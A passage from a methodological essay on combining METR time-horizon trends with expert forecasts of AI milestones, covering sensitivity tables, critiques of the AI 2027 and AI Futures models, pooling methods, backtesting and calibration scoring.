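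But its estimate for the first year may be too low. Reaching 2,000 hours by December 2027 would require a doubling about every 63 days, twice the recent pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic on the company's own index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautions that growth before the speed-up may have been unusually slow. Applying the 1.9 factor to the trend anyway moves the trend's date from 2028.7 to 2027.9. With the expert forecasts unchanged, the log version then gives a median of 2029.0 and a 12% chance by December 2027.

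The log scale, however, is very sensitive to dates close to the present. If the first expert had said 2027.0 instead of 2028.5, the median would move a full year earlier, compared with three months in the unrepaired version (d). That forecast implies a wait of only four weeks, and the logarithm of so short a wait is so low that one expert can outweigh the others. An analyst with such a forecast should measure the wait from the day the expert gave it, or fall back on truncation.

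### Which input matters most

The next table repeats the calculation for different correlations and for three values of the trend's standard deviation. It uses normal distributions without a repair, so that its entries are comparable with versions (b) to (d). An asterisk marks cases where one source's weight would have been negative and was set to zero.

| Correlation among experts | Correlation with the trend | Trend ± 1.5 years | Trend ± 2 years | Trend ± 3 years |
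|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 2029.3 ± 1.2 | 2029.6 ± 1.4 | 2029.9 ± 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 2029.0 ± 1.5 | 2029.5 ± 1.8 | 2030.3 ± 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 2028.7 ± 1.5* | 2029.4 ± 2.0 | 2030.5 ± 2.1* |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2029.2 ± 1.3 | 2029.4 ± 1.6 | 2029.8 ± 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2028.9 ± 1.5 | 2029.2 ± 1.9 | 2029.9 ± 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2028.7 ± 1.5* | 2028.9 ± 2.0 | 2030.1 ± 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2029.1 ± 1.3 | 2029.3 ± 1.6 | 2029.7 ± 2.0 |
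| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2028.8 ± 1.5 | 2029.1 ± 1.9 | 2029.7 ± 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2028.7 ± 1.5* | 2028.9 ± 2.0 | 2029.8 ± 2.6 |

The trend's standard deviation matters most. Raising it from 1.5 to 3 years makes the date in every row later, by seven months to almost two years, and widens every forecast. In the middle row, the date moves a year later and the forecast's standard deviation grows by 0.8 years.

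The experts' correlation with the trend has the next-largest effect, mainly on the width of the estimate. With the trend at ± 3 years and the experts' correlation with one another at 0.6, raising the correlation with the trend from 0 to 0.6 moves the date by less than five months but adds more than half a year to the standard deviation. The date can move in either direction, because a higher correlation shifts weight toward whichever is more accurate, the trend or the experts' average.

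When the trend estimate is precise, the correlation among the experts has almost no effect on the combined date, because the experts already get little weight. The effect is larger when the trend estimate is uncertain by ± 3 years. In that case, with the experts' correlation to the trend held at 0.4, raising the correlation among the experts from 0.3 to 0.8 moves the combined date seven months closer to the trend's date.

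All of these entries keep the experts' standard deviation at 3 years. If the analyst widens it by a factor of 1.5 to account for overconfidence, version (d) gives 2029.2 ± 2.8 instead of 2029.9 ± 2.3. The date therefore depends largely on how uncertain the trend extrapolation is relative to the expert forecasts, and she should estimate this before refining the correlations.

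## How published AI timelines have combined trends and judgement

None of the published timelines below includes a number for how strongly the experts' errors follow the trend's error, which the worked example needed, and none fits a single likelihood to trend data and correlated forecasts. They use judgement to set a model's parameters, adjust the model's output by hand, or take a weighted average of finished forecasts.

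### AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. To support it, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the leading company would have a *superhuman coder*. This is an AI that codes 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human research engineer.

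Their first method, time-horizon extension, starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and extends METR's trend to the horizon a superhuman coder would need. The second, benchmarks and gaps, starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch also made estimates with the second method. Each party then gave an "all-things-considered" date, which allows for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics.

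| Median (80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

These eight medians come from five people who shared much of their evidence. Lifland and Jurkovic used the same doubling time, 4.5 months with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9, which they chose by weighing several published trends. Their estimates of the horizon a superhuman coder needs differed by a factor of about 80. Lifland chose ten work-years, which is 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes, and Jurkovic chose one and a half work-months, which is 9.9 doublings. An error in the doubling time would still move both dates in the same direction. If each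 doubling takes a month longer than they assumed, Lifland's date is 16 months too early and Jurkovic's is 10 months too early, before any allowance for AI speeding up research.

The forecasters also shared inputs in the second method. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same range for the RE-Bench date, September 2025 to January 2031. Jurkovic adopted Lifland's reasoning on large codebases and mostly agreed with him on cost and speed. FutureSearch judged most of the gaps to be much larger. Its median estimates for all gaps except time horizon add up to 62 months, compared with 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. Most of the private information in this forecast is in FutureSearch's gap estimates.

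Lifland and Jurkovic drew the sizes of the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, because if one gap turns out to be hard to close, the others probably will too. For six gaps with equal spreads, this makes the standard deviation of the total about 2.1 times what it would be if the gaps were independent. But this correlation is between parts of one person's forecast, and they didn't model any correlation between the errors of different forecasters. The three parties published their dates side by side without combining them, so they didn't claim any extra precision from agreement. A reader who averages the dates has to estimate how correlated the forecasters' errors are.

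### The dispute over judgement inside the model

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the model after going through its code. One of his complaints was about RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which put the date of matching the best humans in 2026, but the simulation used the forecasters' own ranges instead, and Lifland's ran to 2031. The curve also depended on a ceiling that Lifland and Jurkovic had chosen by judgement. When the critic estimated the ceiling from the data, the curve levelled off almost immediately, below the score that the method required.

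Lifland answered that the curve had informed his range. If it did, most of the uncertainty in the range must come from his judgement and not from the data.

The critic's main target was the assumption that progress might be faster than exponential. Lifland gave this a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. In this version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so even infinitely many doublings take a finite time:

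$$4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The critic pointed out that this would be true even if the horizon started at a few nanoseconds, and that the original model included no error range for the 10%.

The forecasters replied that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also start from a longer doubling time, because the pace depends on how capable AI already is. They also defended faster-than-exponential growth itself, arguing that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so the trend must bend upwards at some point. These are reasonable answers, but neither supports the particular figure of 10%. At 8%, close to the value they later preferred, the 45 months become 56 months.

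He also found that the model implied implausibly slow AI research in the past. This led the forecasters to a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the bug shifted the median by about nine months. Fixing it, along with other corrections, moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

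Lifland's all-things-considered median had been 2030 from the start. He had moved his forecast later than both models because he expected them to contain mistakes he didn't know about, and they did. (The milestone hasn't arrived, so this shows only that his adjustment anticipated the corrections, not that 2030 is right.)

The two sides also disagreed about what such a model is for. The critic thinks people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong theory or a good test against data behind it. The forecasters think the alternative is intuition alone, which they consider worse than intuition with a model. They have the stronger argument on whether to build models. But the results still depend on guesses, even after 5,000 simulations, so an analyst who combines AI 2027's dates with METR's trend should treat those dates as judgemental forecasts that already incorporate the trend.

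### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 model with one that forecasts when the Automated Coder, an AI that can take over a company's coding, will arrive. The new model projects *effective compute*, computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and uses METR's measurements to relate it to the time horizon. In the model, an Automated Coder arrives when the horizon reaches a level each forecaster chooses.

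The current doubling time is estimated from measured past horizons, and the estimate depends on which period one trusts. The required horizon is a judgement, and the extent to which later doublings get easier is mostly a judgement too. The project acknowledges that many of its parameters are "intuitive guesses". A single guess can affect the forecast more than years of measurements. With Daniel Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, assuming a purely exponential trend, in which doublings do not get easier, delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

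Rebuilding the model had an equally large effect. With median parameters and faster-than-exponential growth, the old model put the arrival of a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. About two of the five years came from AI speeding up progress less before that point. New parameter values, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments need each added about one year. The forecasters report that these modelling changes shifted their views more than the new evidence did. A standard deviation of 1.5 years for a trend, as in the worked example, would make revisions of this size unlikely.

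The forecasters then adjusted the output by hand. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides. He intuitively expected earlier dates, but wrote that he was mostly going with the model. His λ in the joint model is therefore high, and his forecast adds little to the trend except in its tails. He also mentioned private information that he expected to make his forecast somewhat earlier. That would be new evidence, but nobody else can tell how much of it other forecasters already know.

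### One model counted as two kinds of evidence

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project gave four reasons for moving Kokotajlo's median about a year and a half earlier. One was that he had lowered his threshold from an 80% horizon of three work-years to one work-year. The project doesn't report the effect of this change alone, but the lower threshold removes log₂ 3 = 1.58 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time of four months. On the accelerating curve he prefers, the effect would be smaller. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount though his threshold didn't change, so the faster trend probably explains most of both moves.

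Kokotajlo lowered the threshold because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and the same update added Opus 4.6's measured horizon to the trend data. Opus 4.6 therefore brought his date forward twice, by raising the curve and by lowering the level that the curve has to reach. This is legitimate if he was impressed by something METR's tasks don't measure, such as how useful the model is in real projects. If he was partly reacting to its benchmark results, he counted some of the evidence twice.

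The threshold also depends on reasoning that others find hard to check. In a reply to a reader, published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland describes Kokotajlo's argument that an Automated Coder only needs a horizon long enough for its further improvement to outpace the tasks it meets. Lifland says he doesn't feel he fully understands the argument.

### Three methods that agree

The forecasters have since added two alternatives to the time horizon, as the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, on the assumption that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. In the simplest version, the remaining wait is

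$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} = 21 \text{ months}$$

Counting from August 2026, that gives about May 2028.

His own reading of surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would make the date six months earlier. He chose a doubling time of five months partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought uplift grows more slowly. His date therefore already reflects some of their opinion.

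Each forecaster weights the three methods and pools the results. Kokotajlo was struck that all three "gave basically the same answer, independently", which made him slightly more confident. By "independently" he means that he guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied. The authors concede in the update that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

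Even if the guesses were perfectly blind, the three methods' errors would be correlated. The methods differ mainly in how they set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, and all three use the same projection of computing power and algorithms to convert that amount into a date. If the projection is too fast, all three dates are too early. If the correlation between each pair of methods' errors were 0.7, for example, the three methods would count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.7) = 1.25 independent methods. That would justify a small increase in confidence, about the size of Kokotajlo's.

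METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version of the AI Futures Model that one of METR's researchers made. Agreement between the two models would be weak confirmation, since they share much of their structure.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, adjusted the model's results differently because he found them too confident. He lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

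All three now forecast what will happen if progress goes as fast as technically feasible. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this, and some authors had assumed it while others hadn't thought much about it. Because every forecast now excludes a political or voluntary slowdown, an analyst can account for its probability once, at the end.

### Epoch's review and two ways of pooling

Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed five explicit models and five judgement-based forecasts of transformative or general AI, most of them from 2022 or earlier. Eight staff members then weighted each model by how likely its assumptions were to be essentially accurate, and each judgement-based forecast by how likely its author was to be well calibrated.

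Half the weight among the models went to Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, which estimates the computing power AI needs by comparison with brains and evolution. The largest share among the judgements, 40%, went to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong track records.

| | Five models | Five judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 8% | 25% |
| Chance by 2050 | 27% | 57% |
| Chance by 2100 | 54% | 88% |
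| Median | 2089 | 2045 |

The models' combined result depended heavily on the weights. Individual staff members gave biological anchors between 14% and 83% of the weight, and applying each person's weights separately gives a chance by 2050 of about 16% to 41%.

Epoch AI pooled the two groups differently. For the models, it used the opinion pool described earlier, also called a *linear pool*. This weighted average is the right formula if exactly one model is correct and each weight is the probability that its model is the correct one. Epoch AI gives this justification, but because the weights have to sum to one, the formula assigns no probability to all five models being wrong.

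For the judgements it used the geometric mean of the odds:

$$\frac{F(t)}{1-F(t)} = \prod_i \left(\frac{F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}\right)^{w_i}$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is source i's probability of arrival by date t, and $w_i$ is its weight. For a yes-or-no question this is a *logarithmic pool*, which multiplies probabilities raised to the power of their weights. It treats the forecasts as different readings of one body of evidence rather than as rival theories, one of which is true. Confident forecasts also affect the result more than they would in a linear pool. If one source gives 1% and another 50%, the linear pool with equal weights gives 25.5% and the logarithmic pool about 9%. If any source gives exactly zero, the logarithmic pool also gives zero.

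The choice of pooling method matters little when forecasts are close together. For the five judgements, both pools give 57% by 2050. Epoch AI also refitted the eight individual Samotsvety forecasts and pooled them by the geometric mean of odds. This gave a median of 2043 and a 60% chance by 2050, close to Samotsvety's own aggregate. For the five models, a logarithmic pool would lower the 2050 probability by about five percentage points. Because the pooled curve rises by only about half a point a year after 2050, a shift of that size there would move a date by roughly a decade.

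The two pools also treat shared evidence differently. In a logarithmic pool of whole distributions, the sum of the weights determines how much of the evidence counts as new. The table below shows this for a trend date of 2028.7 ± 2 years and an expert date of 2030.5 ± 3 years, with equal weights and no other information about the date.

| Method | Date | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2029.6 | 2.7 years |
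| Logarithmic pool, weights sum to 1 | 2029.3 | 2.4 years |
| Logarithmic pool, weights sum to 1.5 | 2029.3 | 1.9 years |
| Logarithmic pool, weights sum to 2 | 2029.3 | 1.7 years |

If the weights in a logarithmic pool of two forecasts sum to one, pooling two identical forecasts returns the same forecast, as in a linear pool. If each forecast has a weight of one, for a total of two, the pool multiplies the distributions, which is correct if their errors are independent. A total between one and two represents partly shared evidence, much as an effective number of experts does. Forecasters who use a total of one therefore assume complete overlap, usually without saying so. This guards against making the combined distribution too narrow, but it still gives repeated sources too much weight.

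This happened in Epoch AI's judgement group, where Cotra's personal forecast received 17% of the weight. She derived it from an updated version of her biological anchors model, and staff who gave the model more weight tended to give her forecast more weight too. Samotsvety's forecasters had also moved towards models of this kind, which was a large factor in their earlier dates.

Epoch AI largely avoided double counting by keeping model-based forecasts separate from judgement-based ones. It describes the models as "prior-forming" and the judgements as "posterior-forming", since forecasters may already have used the models as inputs. Averaging the models' 2089 with the judgements' 2045 could therefore count the models twice.

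### One model with three sets of inputs

A forecast can also use judgement only to set a model's parameters. Epoch's 2023 Direct Approach model uses *scaling laws*, the measured relation between computing power and performance, to estimate how much computing power transformative AI needs. It then projects when a company will be able to afford that much. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, ran the model with inputs from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast and debated for four months in 2022.

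| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

(Epoch's ranges are 80% intervals and the others are 90% intervals, so they aren't strictly comparable. Epoch also had research that appeared after the tournament.)

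The medians are 29 years apart, although every column uses the same method to estimate the required computing power. Spending growth made the largest difference, followed by progress in algorithms. A date from this model therefore depends heavily on the judgement of whoever chose those two numbers, even if it looks like a trend extrapolation.

The 29 years still understate the uncertainty because all three dates share the model's structure. If the scaling laws are a poor guide to what transformative AI needs, all three dates are wrong. Treating them as independent forecasts would count the same assumption about scaling laws three times.

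The forecasters' own estimates were much lower than the model's. The tournament's follow-up survey asked for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, which it defined as a year in which world output grows by more than 15%. The model gave 53% with the superforecasters' inputs, but the superforecasters themselves said 3.75%. With the experts' inputs it gave 65%, while the experts said 16%.

Some of the difference may come from the definition, since an AI could meet the model's standard without causing such growth. But the superforecasters must also have doubted the model itself. If they had given it a probability m of being right, their answer should have been at least 53% × m, so m could be no more than about 7%. For the experts the limit is 25%. (This treats the group medians as one person's beliefs, so it's only a rough guide.)

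Asking experts for a model's parameters doesn't reveal what date they expect, because they answer within the model they are given and their doubts about it don't show up in the result. An analyst who uses experts' growth rates as a prior on the slope should also ask how likely they think it is that the trend is relevant at all. If she uses both their parameters and their dates, she needs to include a correlation between the two, because they come from the same people.

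### Informal synthesis or an explicit joint model

The best argument for informal synthesis is that there are no data on the most important quantities in a joint model. Nobody has measured how much of a trend's error experts repeat, so the analyst has to guess it either way, and she may find it easier to judge a date than a covariance. A good forecaster can also use information that the model's parameters leave out. Lifland allowed for mistakes he couldn't name, and the tournament's forecasters rejected a model's conclusion after supplying its inputs. A formal calculation would have left out both doubts unless its author had included the chance that the model was wrong.

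But people are poor at keeping track of overlap in their heads. When three methods agree, an analyst can easily miss that they share a projection of computing power, or let one impressive AI system change both the curve and the threshold. A joint model requires the analyst to specify where each piece of evidence enters and to put a number on each overlap. Others can then dispute the number and rerun the calculation, which they can't do with a hand-drawn distribution. The critic of AI 2027 could check its curves in a similar way because the code was public.

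A rough estimate of the overlap is usually better than none, because anyone who averages forecasts and grows more confident when they agree has already assumed a correlation well below one. An analyst should therefore combine the trend and the forecasts in a joint model, with wide priors on the correlations and an explicit probability that the trend is irrelevant to the milestone. If she still disagrees with the result, she can publish her adjustment and her reasons next to it, as the AI Futures forecasters do. She should first check that the model doesn't already include those reasons.

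## Testing the combined forecast and updating it

An analyst can't score a forecast for 2029 yet, but she can backtest her method on a milestone that AI has already reached, using only evidence from before it was reached. She also scores the trend alone, the experts alone and an equal-weight average of the two, to see whether the joint model improves on them enough to justify its complexity.

### Freezing the evidence

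The trend has to use the measurements METR had published by the chosen date, without later revisions. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* quotes METR's first estimate for the Anthropic model, which had a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By October 2026, METR's data file gave almost the same horizon, 4.9 hours, but a narrower interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A fit that weights models by the precision of their estimates would give Opus 4.5 about three times as much weight with the newer interval as with the original one.

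Expert forecasts need the same care. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened. As a result, some forecasters seem to have reasoned from a score of 55% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and others from 72%.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as the arrival date. METR warns that it may measure a model long after release or not at all. A trend line through release dates can therefore give a different date for the same event than a survey question that resolves when METR publishes.

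The priors are the hardest part to fix as of a past date, because someone who knows that progress sped up in 2026 can easily choose a structural spread for 2025 that covers the speedup. The forecaster should set the spread and the correlations by a rule that uses only data from before the test date, and apply the same rule to every test date.

A backtest also favours early forecasts if it includes only milestones that AI has reached. Such a test would leave out a milestone that everyone expected to arrive in 2025 but that still hasn't. The analyst should include every milestone that the sources gave a date for, even if it is overdue.

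### The logarithmic score and interval coverage

The *logarithmic score* of a forecast is

$$S = \ln p(y)$$

where y is the date on which the milestone arrived and p is the probability density that the forecast gave to that date. Higher is better. For a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, this becomes

$$S = -\ln\!\left(s\sqrt{2\pi}\right) - \frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2}$$

The first term lowers the score when the range is wide, and the second lowers it when the forecast misses, by more if the range was narrow. For an overdue milestone, the score is ln(1 − F(t)), the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to arrival after today's date t. A forecast that gave a 95% probability to arrival by now scores −3.0.

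*Interval coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, which should be about 90% for 90% intervals.

Suppose the milestone arrived 12 months after the freeze date. The trend forecast was 16 months with a standard deviation of 4, and the experts' average forecast was 22 months with a standard deviation of 6. The equal-weight average below is an opinion pool of the two distributions.

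| Forecast | Months after freeze | 90% interval | Contains 12? | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | 16.0 ± 4.0 | 9.4–22.6 | Yes | −2.81 |
| Experts alone | 22.0 ± 6.0 | 12.1–31.9 | No | −4.10 |
| Equal-weight average | 19.0 ± 5.9 | 10.2–29.7 | Yes | −3.26 |
| Joint model, error correlation 0.5 | 16.9 ± 3.9 | 10.4–23.3 | Yes | −3.05 |
| Joint model, error correlation 0 | 17.8 ± 3.3 | 12.4–23.3 | No | −3.66 |

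The two joint models' log scores differ by 0.61, so the model with correlated errors gave the true date 1.8 times as much probability density as the one that assumed independence. Assuming independence hurt the forecast here by moving it towards the experts and making its range too narrow.

The outcome of one milestone is very weak evidence of whether a forecast's intervals are well calibrated, and ten outcomes are only slightly better. Even if the ten outcomes were independent and the 90% intervals were exactly right, two or more outcomes would fall outside their intervals 26% of the time. Forecasters can also raise their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, by stating very wide ranges, so the analyst should report coverage alongside the average log score.

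### The forecast combination puzzle

In practice, the optimal weights from the covariance matrix often do worse than equal weights, which couldn't happen if the matrix were right. Wang and colleagues call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. They cite comparisons going back to a 1982 competition with 1,001 time series, in which the simple average outperformed the individual models. In a later study of forecasts for economic growth and unemployment, few weighting schemes beat the simple average.

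Error in the estimated covariances explains much of it. Let w be the experts' weight, w* the best possible weight, V* the variance of the combined error at that weight, and $V_D$ the variance of the difference between the two sources' errors. Any other weight gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(w) = V^* + (w-w^*)^2\,V_D$$

With equal weights, the extra variance is $(\tfrac12 - w^*)^2 V_D$, however much data there is. The analyst can instead pick the weight that would have worked best on $n$ past milestones. The extra variance then averages $V^*/(n-2)$, if the errors are normal, unbiased and independent across milestones.

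In the example above, with a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the experts is 0.14 and V* is 15.4. Equal weights on the two dates raise the variance to 19.0, and weights estimated from five past milestones raise it to 20.6. The analyst needs at least seven milestones for estimated weights to do better than equal weights. If the experts' standard deviation were 5 months instead of 6, it would be closer to that of the trend, equal weights would raise the variance by less, and she would need at least 17 milestones.

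Estimating weights adds more variance when there are more sources. With k sources and n milestones, the extra variance is V*(k − 1)/(n − k), so estimating weights for five sources from ten milestones adds 80% to the variance.

This is a strong argument against a joint model whose correlations are estimated from a handful of resolved AI questions, but a much weaker one against a model whose correlations come from judgement. To beat equal weights, a judged weight only has to be closer to w* than 0.5 is. In the example, any weight on the experts between 0 and 0.5 does so. An analyst with good reason to think the trend is more accurate doesn't need to know how much more accurate it is. Without such a reason, she should use equal weights.

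Equal weighting also requires deciding what counts as one source. In the worked example for a work-year horizon, averaging the trend with the panel as one source gives 2029.6, while averaging it with the four experts as separate sources gives 2030.1. Wang and colleagues review forecasts from "separate and non-interfering models", but experts who read each other's posts can influence each other's forecasts.

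Equal weights also don't determine the width of the range. In the example, the equal-weight average of the dates has a standard deviation of 4.4 months, but an analyst who ignored the correlation would report 3.6. A joint model that predicts dates only as accurately as the simple average can still be useful if its intervals are better, which is a reason to compare log scores as well as average errors.

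### Resolved questions about AI

A small backtest can use real forecasts from the survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The milestone is the first published 80% time horizon of at least 3 hours, and the evidence cutoff is April 20, when the best was 1.5 hours. The trend forecast assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, which doubled every 131 days in the fit that METR had published in January. The expert forecast spreads the growth to the experts' median of 3.4 hours evenly over the rest of the year.

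| Forecast | Date for 3 hours | Days late |
|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | August 29 | 113 |
| Median expert | November 22 | 198 |
| Equal-weight average | October 10 | 155 |

The Mythos preview passed 3 hours on May 8. The trend and the expert forecasts both predicted a later date, and the trend was closer, so no average of the two could have beaten it. A joint model can't correct an error that both sources share, but at best its range is wide enough to include the outcome.

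The forecasters could still look accurate on the survey's own question, the best 80% horizon by the end of 2026. The public's median was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. When Metavert read METR's data file on October 6, the last logged update was still the one from May 8. If the Mythos preview's 3 hours 6 minutes remains the best result, the three groups will have missed by less than a fifth of a doubling, even though they expected most of the year's growth to come after May. If METR instead publishes a 6-hour horizon, all three medians will have been too low by 0.8 to 1 doubling. Because the medians are so close together, the three groups would share nearly all of a large miss.

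A new value may also be hard to compare with the old ones, because METR extended its task suite in November. The old values are noisy too. For Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert lists an 80% horizon of 70 minutes with a 95% interval of 27 to 170 minutes, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 doublings. An analyst who scores a forecast against such a measurement should add the measurement's variance to the forecast's own, or she will count METR's measurement error as forecast error.

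In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, an apparent error of about four years. However, a reader's comment on the institute's post points out that the set had only 15 problems. The previous leaders had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total, while GPT-5.2 solved five. If a model had a 14% chance on each problem independently, it would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the best of several models would do so more often. The experts probably underestimated the pace of progress, but five solved problems are too few to tell by how much. The institute's earlier work found the same bias on three other benchmarks.

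Judgement sometimes improves on the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how she forecast in January what the best 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. Because recent progress might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Within two months, Opus 4.6 had raised the best horizon from about 5 hours to about 12, which in doublings was more than half of the growth she had expected for the year. She had adjusted the trend in the right direction, but probably by too little.

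A different group, the 421 respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analyses, forecast benchmark results more accurately. The survey's organisers recruited most of them through social media and a newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark, end of 2025 | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
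| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

The forecasters underestimated four of the five, two of them only slightly, and overestimated one. So forecasters don't always underestimate progress, and their shared error depends on who is on the panel. The same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. They gave chances of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its risk rating in three areas, and it raised all three. Their average log score on those three forecasts was −0.72, slightly worse than the −0.69 they would have got by saying 50% each time.

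Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so an analyst can't use these results to decide which group's long-range dates to give more weight.

### Why related questions are fewer tests than they seem

Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the table are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. One unexpectedly good training method could raise all five, so they aren't five separate tests.

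The same problem affects *Cooke's Classical Model*, a well-known method of weighting experts by their record. Each expert first gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows and the expert doesn't. The quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If $s_k$ is the share that in fact falls in bin k and $p_k$ the share that should, the method computes

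$$T = 2N\sum_k s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

for N seeds. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Her weight in the final pool is that score multiplied by a measure of how narrow her ranges are.

The calculation of chance assumes independent seeds. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that when seeds share a common driver, a single surprise pushes many answers into the same bins and makes a well-calibrated expert look badly calibrated. In his simulations, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. Adding more seeds from the same source made the problem worse. At one level of dependence, the rejection rate rose from 26% with 30 seeds to 62% with 100.

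His simplest correction divides the number of seeds, N, by a *design effect* that grows with the correlations between them, and uses the resulting effective number of seeds in place of N. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seeds were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones.

Suppose an expert has dated 20 AI milestones that have since arrived. The bins should hold 1, 9, 9 and 1 of them, from earliest to latest, but they hold 4, 11, 5 and 0 because progress was faster than she expected. T is 9.6 and her calibration score is 0.02. If the 20 milestones are worth only 12 independent ones, T falls to 5.8 and the score rises to 0.12. Her weight becomes more than five times as large, though nothing about her forecasts has changed. (Everyone else who faced the same surprise also gets a higher score, so the relative weights may change less.)

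Adding related questions helps only up to a point. Calleo shows that if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent seeds. Dependence also makes real flaws harder to find. The test detects a moderate bias 54% of the time with 30 independent seeds, but only about a quarter of the time with strongly dependent ones, after removing false alarms.

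The analyst can't tell from the correction, or from any record of a single period, whether an expert was biased or unlucky, so Calleo's estimator of the dependence ignores shifts common to all of that expert's answers. To distinguish bias from bad luck, the analyst needs outcomes from several periods with different surprises, or questions about different subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions in the institute's 2022 tournament have resolved, on subjects including AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. A single surprise is less likely to affect all of these questions, but most of them are also weaker evidence about forecasts of AI.

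### Updating when METR measures a new model

A new measurement is both a test of the old forecast and evidence for the next one. The analyst should work in this order:

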